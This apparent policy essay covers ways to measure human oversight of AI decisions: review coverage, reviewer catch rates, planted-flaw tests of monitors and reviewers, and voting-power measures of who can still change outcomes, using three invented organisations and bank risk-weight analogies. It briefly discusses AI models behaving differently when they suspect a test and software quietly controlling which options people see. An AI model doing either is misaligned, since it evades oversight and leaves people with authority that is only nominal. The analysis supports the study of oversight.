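Published figures on how often people check AI agents vary far more than those for the invented organisations. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 73% of tool calls had a person "in the loop in some way". A tool call is a single action an agent takes through other software, such as running a program or sending a message. Anthropic sampled 998,481 calls at random from customers who build on its models, and Claude classified each one from its context. Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval step, and only 0.8% as irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer.

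Nine months later, Pistillo and colleagues calculated a figure for the agents that Anthropic uses internally. Anthropic doesn't publish how many transcripts, or records of an agent's activity, these agents produce. It does report that an AI monitor on its most-used internal platform flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and that this is one or two in every thousand. The total must then be between 50 and 100 million a week, of which people review about 50:

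50 / 50 million = 0.0001%

50 / 100 million = 0.00005%

The February figure is at least 730,000 times as large. Most of the gap probably comes from what each figure counts as a check. The 73% includes any human involvement that Claude could infer from the record. In a manual review, Anthropic found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For example, an agent may be processing a message that a person wrote earlier, without that person steering the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its estimate as an upper bound. An equally loose count at the welfare office could reach 100%, because a claimant filled in each form.

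The 0.0001% counts only the transcripts that people read after the monitor had flagged them and other software had filtered and summarised the results. It leaves out the engineers who gave the agents their tasks and used their output, although Anthropic's automation levels imply that people still direct or supervise all the work it measured. The units also differ, because one transcript can contain many tool calls. The agents differ too, and a customer's booking assistant may need very different supervision from an agent that runs experiments inside a laboratory.

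Neither figure can be converted into a detection rate. The 50 transcripts are far from a random sample, because a software monitor selected them as more suspicious than the rest. Reviewers may therefore see a much larger share of the serious problems than 0.0001%, depending on how good the monitor is.

Coverage can also fall because people change how they supervise. Anthropic studied the use of Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. New users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary, and it advises against rules that require people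 to approve every action.

That interpretation is plausible, though it also suits a company that sells the agent. The change would count as a loss of oversight if measured by review coverage, but as a gain if measured by interruption rate. To find out which measure is right, someone would have to count the mistakes that each group of users caught.

The study also casts some doubt on the assumption that flaws are spread evenly. People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. If complex tasks contain more of the flaws, multiplying average coverage by the catch rate will overstate the share of flaws that people detect.

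### Review in name only

A person can sign off on decisions while barely reviewing them. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims where the treatment wasn't one that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis, and the doctors refused them in batches. Cigna disputed the account. A doctor signed every refusal, so coverage was complete on paper, but 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical file.

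European law tries to prevent this kind of review without quantifying it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even when it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

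Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation has a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. European data protection authorities have tried to close this gap through guidance. They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and they do not accept a token review.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits and emergency triage, so it would cover all three invented organisations if they were in the EU.

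These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on that list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

Neither article sets a minimum for coverage, time per case or catch rate. The AI Act comes closest in its rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a watch list. At least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each independently noticed half of the false matches, the pair would catch 75%, but the second person would add nothing when both trusted the same misleading photograph.

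### Do reviewers catch errors?

Recent experiments give some idea of catch rates when reviewers have time to read. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers approve or refuse an AI agent's proposed actions. Each made 12 decisions, and in half of them the action broke a restriction the user had set.

In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies individual invoice rows into a file and later asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is on the approved list and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

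Hossain and colleagues divided the volunteers into four groups of 20, which saw different amounts of information:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests refused | Sound requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The above, with its exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The above, with the user's restriction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
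| The same facts as the log, organised around the action's consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

The share of unsafe requests that reviewers refused is a catch rate. Reviewers given a conventional prompt missed more than half of the violations, and most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The adjusted difference between the last two groups was 7.9 percentage points against the log, but this could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 3.8 points favouring the log to 19.7 points against it. The reviewers were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory.

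Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, whereas only 1% of the AI decisions at the invented organisations are flawed. People who almost never see a flaw may stop looking for one, so catch rates in real work could well be lower. False alarms are also a bigger problem when flaws are rare. If the welfare office's reviewers did as well as the best group of volunteers, they would catch about 68 of the 90 flawed decisions among the 9,000 they review. They would also object to about 1,260 of the 8,910 sound ones. A catch rate needs a false-alarm rate beside it, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a catch rate of 100%.

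*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of how people check an agent's work. Participants missed small errors that had large effects when the display listed and summarised the agent's steps. A new design that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. An organisation that tracked only its reviewers' speed and confidence would have concluded that its review had improved.

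People may also defer to an agent that frames the choice for them. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which researchers secretly assigned people's AI agents an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. They would presumably have chosen it fairly often anyway, so the agent's influence accounts for only part of the 86%.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gives a reason for caution about all these results. It argues that oversight research is disconnected from practice because it consists mostly of conceptual work and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Unlike a hospital reviewer, a volunteer who spends 20 minutes on imaginary invoices has no queue of patients and no manager counting cases. The experiments are good evidence that catch rates depend on what reviewers can see, but the hospital could not assume that its own reviewers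 would catch errors at the same rate.

### Planting flaws to measure detection

The hospital could measure its rate directly by planting flawed decisions among the real ones and counting how many its reviewers find. Pistillo and colleagues propose such tests for AI laboratories. Testers would plant known flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, throughout the agents' work and measure the share that neither the AI monitors nor the human reviewers caught. For decisions that a company reserves for people, a similar test could count how many deliberately flawed AI proposals they overrule. AI companies have begun to test their monitors with planted flaws, but according to the report nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

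Other fields have used the method for years. The US Transportation Security Administration inserts fake weapons into live X-ray images at airports to measure how often its officers spot them. Along with patients' samples, American clinical laboratories must process samples whose known results are withheld from them, or face sanctions.

Suppose the hospital adds 200 fictitious patients to its software's output, each with an urgency rating that is too low. About 100 of them reach a reviewer, and the reviewers question two. The detection rate is 2 / 200, or 1%. With so few catches, the result depends heavily on chance. A hospital with a true rate of 1% would catch none of the 200 about one time in seven. Adding 2,000 fictitious patients would give a more precise estimate, but reviewers would have to spend time on about 1,000 of them.

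Planted flaws can also help estimate how many mistakes the software makes. In the last section, the hospital could lower its expected loss simply by assuming fewer mistakes. If reviewers catch ten real mistakes in a year, and the test shows that they catch 1% of planted flaws, the software probably made about 1,000 mistakes. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by releasing marked fish and counting how many are in the next catch. The estimate depends on the planted flaws being as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier, the true number of mistakes is higher than 1,000.

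The main weakness of planting flaws is that people who suspect a test behave differently. Pistillo and colleagues say that planted flaws therefore plausibly overstate how often reviewers catch flaws in everyday work, and that AI models also behave differently when they suspect a test. Clinical laboratories usually know which samples are tests, so American rules require them to handle these samples as they would a patient's. Airport officers know that false images will appear but not when. A week of testing that everyone knew about would mostly measure how careful the hospital's reviewers can be for a short time. If the hospital planted flaws all year, its reviewers might stay more alert in general, and the higher detection rate would then be genuine.

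Mistakes also have to be caught in time to help. Pistillo and colleagues would therefore measure the time from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took 2.5 hours to stop the run. That delay would rarely matter to someone waiting for a benefits decision, but a patient in an emergency department could die in that time, and a count of caught mistakes would still include the error.

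### Reviewer time as the missing numerator

In the first section, reviewers with time to spare were a possible numerator for a delegation ratio. Their time is easy to count. If the hospital has two reviewers who each work 1,600 hours a year, they have 192,000 minutes for 50,000 reviews, or 3.84 minutes per review.

Suppose also that the lender has one such reviewer and the welfare office has two (these staffing figures are invented too):

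| Organisation | Reviewer hours a year | Minutes per review | Flaws caught | Reviewer hours per flaw caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 1,600 | 2.4 | 240 | 6.7 |
| Hospital | 3,200 | 3.84 | 10 | 320 |
| Welfare office | 3,200 | 21.3 | 45 | 71 |

Reviewers catch 48 times as many flaws per hour at the lender as at the hospital, so the same number of reviewer hours provides very different protection in the two places. We could try to correct for this by counting the damage prevented. Using the last section's figures, an hour of review prevents about $75 of damage at the lender and $84 at the welfare office, which is surprisingly close. At the hospital, it prevents $9 if a death counts as $300,000 and $313 if a death counts as $10m, assuming that reviewers are as likely to catch a fatal mistake as a harmless one. Converting reviewer time into money therefore requires settling the same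 dispute about the dollar value of a life.

The time a case needs also varies by field. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers decided whether each of 12 court cases met the legal requirements for a default judgment, which is a ruling for one side because the other did not respond. They had up to ten minutes per case, with or without recommendations from an AI system. Ten minutes would be generous for a simple loan form but probably too short for a disputed disability claim.

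When time ran out in that study, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. An office with the same setting would approve whatever its reviewers didn't have time to check, and its log could still show the case as reviewed. Even on the same task, reviewers who spend more time don't necessarily catch more errors. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took longer with the full log than with the reorganised version of the same facts, but did no better.

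A more basic difference is that a bank's capital remains available until a loss uses it up, while the hospital's reviewers use up their time even when nothing fails, because they check sound decisions as well as flawed ones. They also can't save spare hours from a quiet month for a busy one. A fully occupied team therefore has no spare time to absorb a sudden failure.

Pistillo and colleagues give an example in which an incident produces 5,000 flags and people can process only 50 a week. Clearing them would take 100 weeks, although reviewers might work faster in an emergency. Spare reviewer hours are therefore a better candidate for the numerator than total hours, but they protect only against failures that a reviewer can recognise and correct in time.

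### Human review on the five tests

An outsider can measure review coverage from a log, provided everyone agrees on what counts as a review. The 73% and 0.0001% figures show how much the result depends on the definition. The catch rate is harder to measure because it requires a test that the organisation permits and its reviewers don't recognise as a test.

Review rates can't be added across organisations, so a combined rate has to come from the counts behind them. The three organisations together reviewed 99,000 of their 945,000 AI decisions, or 10.5%, and caught 295 of 9,450 flaws, or 3.1%. The lender makes most of the flawed decisions, so it largely determines the combined detection rate. If the hospital stopped reviewing triage, that rate would fall only from 3.1% to 3.0%.

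Detection rates are easier to compare than coverage, because they measure what review achieves. The comparison is most reliable when one hospital repeats the same test every year. Comparisons between sectors depend on how clear the flaws are. Refusing a benefit because of a wrong date of birth is plainly a mistake, but two experienced nurses may disagree about how urgent a patient is, and testers would have to decide which nurse is right.

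The detection rate directly affects harm, since a flaw caught in time may do none. But it does not reflect the amount of delegation. If the welfare office delegated ten times as many decisions with the same flaw and detection rates, it would still report a detection rate of 10%, while uncaught flaws would rise from 405 to 4,050. In a bank's terms, the detection rate could help set a risk weight, but that weight would still have to be multiplied by the amount of delegation.

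Coverage fails the last test badly because it is easy to inflate. The hospital could raise it from 50% to 100% without hiring anyone, by giving its reviewers 1.92 minutes for each patient instead of 3.84. If the catch rate then fell from 2% to 1%, they would still find ten mistakes. A detection rate from planted flaws is harder to inflate, as long as someone other than the hospital chooses the flaws. Otherwise the hospital could plant a few obvious errors, such as heart attacks labelled as sprained ankles, and report that its reviewers had caught them all.

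## Measuring who can still change the outcome

Instead of counting what people and AI systems do, one can measure their power over a decision, meaning who can settle it and who can still change it. Counts can miss this because a reviewer who notices every mistake may still be unable to correct any. If the hospital's nurses can flag a wrong triage ranking but only the software can change it, their catch rate could be perfect while every misranked patient stays in the wrong place in the queue.

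### The RAND model

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American research organisation RAND, propose a measure of who can still change the outcome. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision.

The basic concept is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle an outcome whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. On a board of five that decides by majority, any four members form a decisive coalition, but not a minimal one, because three would be enough. The economist Kenneth Arrow introduced the concept, and later theorists have worked with different grades of decisiveness, as *Arrow's Decisive Coalitions* (2020) explains. Some groups, for example,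 can block an option without being able to secure the one they want.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, which is roughly a map of which groups can settle which decisions
- the size of the minimal coalitions
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, meaning how many of their members are people and how many are AI systems

The model also has a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far a society or organisation is from that state.

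### A committee of three

Suppose the invented hospital has a committee of three that votes on whether a patient gets an intensive-care bed, and two votes are enough. If the members are two doctors and one AI system, the minimal coalitions are the two doctors, or either doctor with the AI system, so every winning pair includes a person. If the hospital replaces one doctor with a second AI system, the two systems can outvote the remaining doctor.

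The Banzhaf index expresses this as a number. A member has a "swing" in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that member, and the index is the member's share of all swings. In this committee, both members of each winning pair have a swing. Nobody has one when all three agree, because any two would still win. There are six swings in total, two for each member, so each member has an index of one third. The people's share of power is therefore two thirds if the committee has two doctors and one third if it has one.

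This treats the two AI systems as separate voters. If both run the same model on the same patient file and always vote alike, they act as one voter with two votes. The winning coalitions are the AI bloc alone and the AI bloc with the doctor. The bloc has a swing in both and the doctor has none, so the doctor's vote never changes the outcome.

| Committee | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI only | People's share of the index |
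|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three doctors | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Two doctors, one AI | 1 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| One doctor, two independent AIs | 0 | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| One doctor, two AIs voting as a bloc | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The committee in the last row has reached the terminal state, though its voting rule is the same as in the first. This state isn't always harmful, so one has to look at who is in the single minimal coalition. A jury of twelve people who must all agree also has only one. The committee's change could also happen on a much larger scale. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few models may in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make.

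Real AI systems would probably fall between the last two rows. The doctor's vote decides the outcome only when the two systems disagree. That would happen half the time if they voted like independent coin tosses, as the index assumes, but only 5% of the time if they agreed on 95% of patients. The hospital could calculate the agreement rate from its records, but would have to interpret it carefully, because most cases may be easy enough that any competent voters would agree.

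*A Recursive Measure of Voting Power* (2021) objects to measuring power only by the chance of being decisive. When all three members vote to give a patient a bed, none of them is decisive, so on this view none of them exercised any power over the result, which seems wrong. The objection matters more when we want to know who deserves credit or blame for a decision than when we want to know whether the doctor could have changed it.

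### How people lose power

Moon and Boudreaux describe three routes by which AI reduces human agency. In one, human disenfranchisement, fewer people have a role in deciding. Suppose the hospital cut the committee from five doctors to three and then to one because software had taken over most of the preparation. The minimal coalition would shrink from three people to two to one. It would still be all human, so an observer who tracked only its composition would miss the change.

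In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain a say in the decision, as when the hospital gives one of them a doctor's seat. There are still three minimal coalitions of two members each, but some now include the AI system. This can happen without formal votes. If a rule gave a patient a bed once the software and one doctor agreed, the software would also be part of a decisive coalition.

The third route is agenda control, in which the AI doesn't vote but influences which options people see. An old puzzle about voting shows how much power this can give. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), three voters rank three alternatives in a way that makes majority voting go round in a circle. Applied to three doctors choosing how to spend the hospital's budget, the rankings would be:

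| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | Scanner | Beds | Nurses |
| Doctor 2 | Beds | Nurses | Scanner |
| Doctor 3 | Nurses | Scanner | Beds |

Two of the three doctors prefer the scanner to beds, two prefer beds to nurses, and two prefer nurses to the scanner. If software prepares a shortlist of two, it can make any of the three options win by choosing which one to leave out. The scanner wins if the list omits nurses, beds win if it omits the scanner, and nurses win if it omits beds. All the voters are people and every minimal coalition is a pair of doctors, as in the top row of the committee table.

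Such circles may be uncommon, but agenda control doesn't depend on them. If all three doctors preferred nurses but the software offered only the scanner and beds, they couldn't choose nurses even though they all agreed.

Military planning may already be an example. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, covers systems that recommend uses of force but don't carry them out. It argues that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it" and that their recommendations are hard to verify under time pressure. A commander could have sole authority to approve a strike and still see only the targets that software had put at the top of a list. The paper also argues that these systems have attracted little policy scrutiny because people wrongly presume that they preserve human judgement.

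### A signature on the only option

Agenda control is a particular problem for rules that require a human signature. Suppose the welfare office's software drafts a refusal without mentioning a hardship exception under which the claimant might have qualified. The clerk can only sign the draft or send it back for the software to redraft.

If only the signature counts legally, the clerk alone is the minimal coalition, and people hold 100% of the Banzhaf index. If the decision needs both the draft and the signature, the software and the clerk form the minimal coalition, and each holds half the index. Either way, every decisive coalition includes a person in all 45,000 cases, so the office does well on composition. But the clerk can only block or delay, while the software determines what there is to sign, which is the gap between formal and real authority described in the first section.

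The model can represent the problem if someone adds the missing option. The software is then decisive by itself in a choice between refusal and the hardship exception, because refusal wins even if the clerk would have preferred the exception, so the composition for that choice is entirely AI. But missing options are hard to identify. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible", since people don't know about the options that an AI has excluded. The office could have an experienced clerk work through a sample of the original files without the drafts, then count how often the software had left out an option that the clerk would have chosen.

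### Tracking the trend

Boudreaux argues in the interview that the trend over time matters most, because, as Kulveit and colleagues also warn, handovers that are each reasonable can add up to a serious loss of human influence. He suggests three signs that an organisation could observe without a formal model:

- how often people override an AI recommendation
- how much time and space they have to decide
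- how much authority the AI has, such as whether it handles one task or many

These should be measured repeatedly, because advice may gain influence after launch. According to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a system that can only give advice "becomes an actor at the rate its user stops second-guessing it", and the system's own output drives that rate. Checking at launch that no single answer can do much harm is therefore not enough. In the welfare office, clerks might override 8% of drafts in the first year and 1% in the third, even though the software's permissions and the signature rules stayed the same.

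The override rate could also have fallen because the drafts improved. If 10% of drafts had serious flaws in the first year and 1.25% in the third, clerks who corrected 80% of the flaws in both years would have produced the same override rates of 8% and 1%. If the flaw rate had stayed at 10%, they would now be correcting at most a tenth of the flaws. An override rate therefore means little without some estimate of how many drafts should have been overridden, which a test with planted flaws could provide.

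Override rates may also depend on whom people think they are overriding. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), participants said they were less willing to adopt a partner's expression when they thought their partner was an AI, and more willing when the expression was close to the group's norm. These are questionnaire answers rather than decisions at work, but they suggest that the office could lower its override rate just by making the drafts look like a colleague's.

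Boudreaux says he sets out his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. An office could turn this habit into a measurement by having clerks record a decision on some cases before they see the software's draft. If they often changed their minds afterwards, and nearly always towards the draft, the software would have considerable influence, whatever the override rate.

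Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making. Boudreaux gives three reasons why its loss might be permanent. AI systems in control would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be costly and complex.

The welfare office could test the second of these by switching its software off for a week. The software decides about 865 cases in a normal week. If the clerks managed 300 of them on top of their own work, the office could cover about 35% of its delegated decisions. This is closer to a capital ratio than the reviewer hours in the last section were, because it compares decisions of the same kind and an outage would use up the clerks' spare capacity. That capacity would not help with a flaw that nobody noticed.

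### Decision power as a unit

The Banzhaf index is a share, so it is dimensionless and can be compared across sectors. If AI systems hold a third of the power on a hospital committee and a third in a legislature, the two figures have the same formal meaning, and neither depends on salaries, tokens or the length of a case file. Moon and Boudreaux similarly consider their metrics applicable to a wide variety of decision-making processes.

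Like automated shares, however, these figures can't be added. Averaging the figures for a hospital committee and a legislature would require weights for how much each body's decisions matter, and a common unit was supposed to provide those weights.

Calculating the index also requires knowing the voting rule. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, applied his index in 1965 to the county board of Nassau, New York, whose six members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes. He assumed that a proposal needed 16 of the 30 votes to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could then pass it, so the other three had no power, despite holding a sixth of the votes. If the threshold had been 19, the two members with 9 votes each would have been one vote short, so each of the three members with the fewest votes would have had some power.

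Most organisations have no written rule as clear as Nassau's. A loan officer may follow the software because a manager asks about every exception, and a hospital's chief doctor may have an unwritten veto. An analyst would have to infer the rule from past decisions, and two honest analysts could easily disagree.

When software decides alone, the rule is clear but the model adds little. The software is the only member of the minimal coalition for each of the 800,000 loan applications that the hypothetical lender delegates, and a loan officer is the only member for each of the other 200,000. The minimal coalitions are therefore 80% AI on average, which is the same as the automated share and depends on the same choices about what counts as one decision.

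An all-human coalition may also control less than it used to. The hospital's committee could consist entirely of doctors but decide only trivial questions because software had taken over the important ones. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds that writers on the subject disagree about what control means. It describes Bales's distinction between disenfranchisement, where AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future, and incapacitation, where they undermine people's power to acquire desirable things. People could keep all their votes and still be incapacitated in this sense.

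Composition can exaggerate the loss of control too. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) also uses social choice theory, but treats a deployed AI system as a way of combining people's conflicting preferences into a decision. On this view, software that faithfully applied benefit rules chosen by voters could be a way for them to exercise collective control. But the RAND metrics would count it as a non-human member of the coalition, just like software that followed its own aims.

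An organisation can also improve its score without giving people more control. Suppose the hospital adds two doctors to the committee on which the two AI systems vote as a bloc. The committee now has five votes and needs three to make a decision, and the people's share of the Banzhaf index rises from 0% to 50%. If the new doctors always vote with the AI systems, every patient gets the same answer as before.

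## Adding up across firms and sectors

The figures so far for the three invented organisations fit in one table, which shows how badly the candidate measures disagree:

| Measure | Lender | Hospital | Welfare office | Most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated share | 80% | 50% | 90% | Welfare office |
| AI decisions a year | 800,000 | 100,000 | 45,000 | Lender |
| Tokens a year | 1.6 billion | 5.0 billion | 0.9 billion | Hospital |
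| Revenue from AI-run processes | $180m | $30m | $0 | Lender |
| Expected loss at $300,000 a death | $4m | $3m | $2.7m | Lender |
| Expected loss at $10m a death | $4m | $100m | $2.7m | Hospital |
| Review coverage (low is worse) | 5% | 50% | 20% | Lender |
| Detection rate (low is worse) | 3% | 1% | 10% | Hospital |

Each organisation is the most exposed on at least one measure. The welfare office has the highest automated share, followed by the lender and then the hospital, but ranking them by tokens reverses the order. If the measures were all rough readings of one hidden quantity, they would mostly give the same order, as three imprecise thermometers would usually show the same room as warmest. Averaging the two measures wouldn't cancel out errors, because the automated share depends on how many decisions people still make and the token count depends on how long the files are.

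Invented figures can show only that such disagreement is possible. It is likely in real organisations too, since the length of a file has little to do with the price of a loan or the number of clerks in an office.

### Weighting the decisions

Bank regulators add up different kinds of assets by weighting each for risk, and one can try the same with decisions. Suppose two panels of experts each give a loan decision a weight of 1. The first panel gives a triage decision 10 and a benefits decision 5, because a triage mistake can kill. The second gives triage 5 and benefits 20, because most wrongful refusals of benefits do lasting harm and most triage mistakes don't.

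| Organisation | AI decisions | First panel's weight | Weighted total | Second panel's weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 800,000 | 1 | 800,000 | 1 | 800,000 |
| Hospital | 100,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 5 | 500,000 |
| Welfare office | 45,000 | 5 | 225,000 | 20 | 900,000 |

The hospital ranks first with one panel's weights and last with the other's, and the welfare office moves the opposite way. Neither panel's weights are unreasonable. The weighted figures can be added, but the total depends as much on the panel's opinions as on what the organisations do. The welfare office overtakes the lender when a benefit decision counts as much as about 17.8 loans, and few people have views precise enough to choose between 17 and 18.

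The expected losses in the table give less arbitrary weights. The expected loss per AI decision is $5 for the lender, $60 for the welfare office, and either $30 or $1,000 for the hospital, depending on the dollar value placed on a life. If a loan decision counts as 1, a benefit decision counts as 12 and a triage decision as 6 or 200. Other people can check this calculation, which makes it better than a panel's opinion. But the gap between 6 and 200 comes entirely from the value placed on a life, which is disputed.

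### How banks got their weights

Banks' weights also began largely as judgement. The first Basel accord, agreed in 1988, sorted assets into a few categories. Debt issued by governments in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had a weight of 0%, claims on banks in those countries 20%, home mortgages 50%, and loans to companies 100%. The categories were so crude that a loan to a profitable manufacturer counted the same as a loan to a failing restaurant. When South Korea joined the OECD in December 1996, the weight on its government's foreign-currency debt fell from 100% to zero. Within a year the country needed an emergency loan from the International Monetary Fund.

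Basel II, agreed in 2004, let large banks estimate risk with their own models. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, give the equation at the core of these models:

expected loss = probability of default × share lost in a default × amount owed

If a company owes a bank $1m, has a 2% chance of defaulting within a year and would probably leave 45% of the debt unpaid if it did, the bank's expected loss is $9,000. The bank covers losses of this size through the interest it charges. It holds capital for much worse years, and the Basel formula is meant to set enough capital to cover losses in all but about one year in a thousand.

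The Basel Committee later tested how far banks' models agreed. It asked 32 large banking groups to rate the same governments, banks and companies, so that any differences would come from the groups' methods and not their assets. Its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) found that the groups largely agreed on which of two borrowers was riskier, but not on how risky either one was.

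To see how much this mattered, the committee assumed that each group had a capital ratio of 10%, then replaced its weights with the median weights of all 32 groups. For 22 of them, the ratio moved by no more than one percentage point. At the extremes, one fell to 7.8% and another rose to 11.8%. This calculation assumes that each group's ratings of the test borrowers were typical of its other lending to governments, banks and companies. It also doesn't show that the outliers were wrong, since the median weights aren't necessarily correct.

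Banks disagreed most about how much they would lose if a government defaulted. Governments rarely default, so banks had few past losses on which to base their estimates, and some relied heavily on expert judgement. For many governments, the middle half of the estimates of the share lost in a default spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Estimates for companies, which default more often, were closer together.

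Banks also had a reason to prefer low estimates, since lower weights let them hold less capital. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) cites this incentive, along with the unexplained variation between banks, as grounds for restricting internal models. The reforms withdrew these models for some assets and added an output floor, so a bank's models may not bring its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the official weights would give.

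For the small bank in the first section, the official weights give $300m, so the floor is $217.5m. If its models gave $180m, its capital ratio would be 22.2% without the floor and 18.4% with it. Countries have been slow to apply the reforms. In late 2025, Britain still planned to introduce its package in January 2027, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025).

Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* explains that American regulators proposed in March 2026 to go further and abolish the internal-model approach for the largest banks. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* adds that the proposal would replace the flat 50% weight on most home mortgages, which the small bank uses, with a scale based on the loan's size relative to the home's value. The United States may thus return to official tables,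 though with finer categories than in 1988.

Bank risk weights remain contested, but regulators could correct them by comparing them with the dollar losses that bad loans eventually produced. They could also see that the estimates were least accurate where losses were rarest.

### Loss records for AI decisions

The lender comes closest to having such records because it learns which approved loans default, but it doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a small random sample of applicants whom its software would refuse, accepting the losses from any defaults as the cost of the information.

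The welfare office could use successful appeals to estimate its error rate, but people who have just lost their income may be the least able to appeal. It would learn more by having an experienced clerk decide 500 randomly chosen cases again. If the clerk found five mistakes, the estimated error rate would be 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%. That sevenfold range doesn't include uncertainty about how much harm each mistake does. A new version of the software could also make the estimate obsolete within months.

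Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, adapt the banks' equation to AI agents:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

The probability of harm depends on how long an agent works without review. If each step has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, an agent that takes 20 steps has about a 2% chance of causing harm at least once, and one that takes 200 steps has about an 18% chance. But Nagaraj and Lee warn that harmful actions are rare and that attackers adapt to the defences, so past rates may be a poor guide. This makes AI decisions more like loans to governments than loans to companies. If the comparison holds, honest assessors would disagree widely about the size of the weights, and the two panels disagreed even about the order.

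Multiplying good estimates of the three factors can still understate the expected loss, because an attack may raise all three at once. Suppose that on 99 days out of 100, an agent has a 1% chance of leaking 100 customer records, at a cost of $10 each. On the hundredth day, an attacker raises the chance to 50%, the number of records to 1,000 and the cost to $50 each. The expected loss averages $260 a day, but averaging each factor separately and then multiplying the averages gives $17. Any score built by multiplying separate estimates, including Mehta's Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), is open to the same error.

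Nagaraj and Lee doubt that a common unit of harm is possible. They see "no defensible exchange rate" between a dollar, an exposed customer record and a breach of the rules, and think that setting one only hides a value judgement in a constant. This seems slightly too strong, since government agencies publicly defend the dollar values they put on lives, and courts regularly award damages for injuries.

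Their alternative is to replace the single score with the set of safeguards that would make a system acceptable. For example, a regulator might let the hospital use its triage software if the hospital either has a nurse review every ranking within five minutes or limits the software to moving patients up the queue. This approach doesn't require an exchange rate between kinds of harm, but it can't produce a total, because nobody can add the hospital's acceptable safeguards to the lender's.

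### Scores relative to the total

One can also remove the units by turning each figure into a share of a total. The Basel Committee does this to identify global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the world's financial system. It uses indicators such as a bank's size, its links to other financial firms and its business abroad. For each indicator, it divides the bank's figure by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. The bank's score is a weighted average of these shares.

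Banks with higher scores need more capital. The 2017 reforms also raised their minimum leverage ratio by half their capital surcharge, so a bank with a surcharge of 2% of risk-weighted assets needs a leverage ratio of 4% instead of 3%.

Applied to the three organisations, with equal weights for three of the measures, the method gives:

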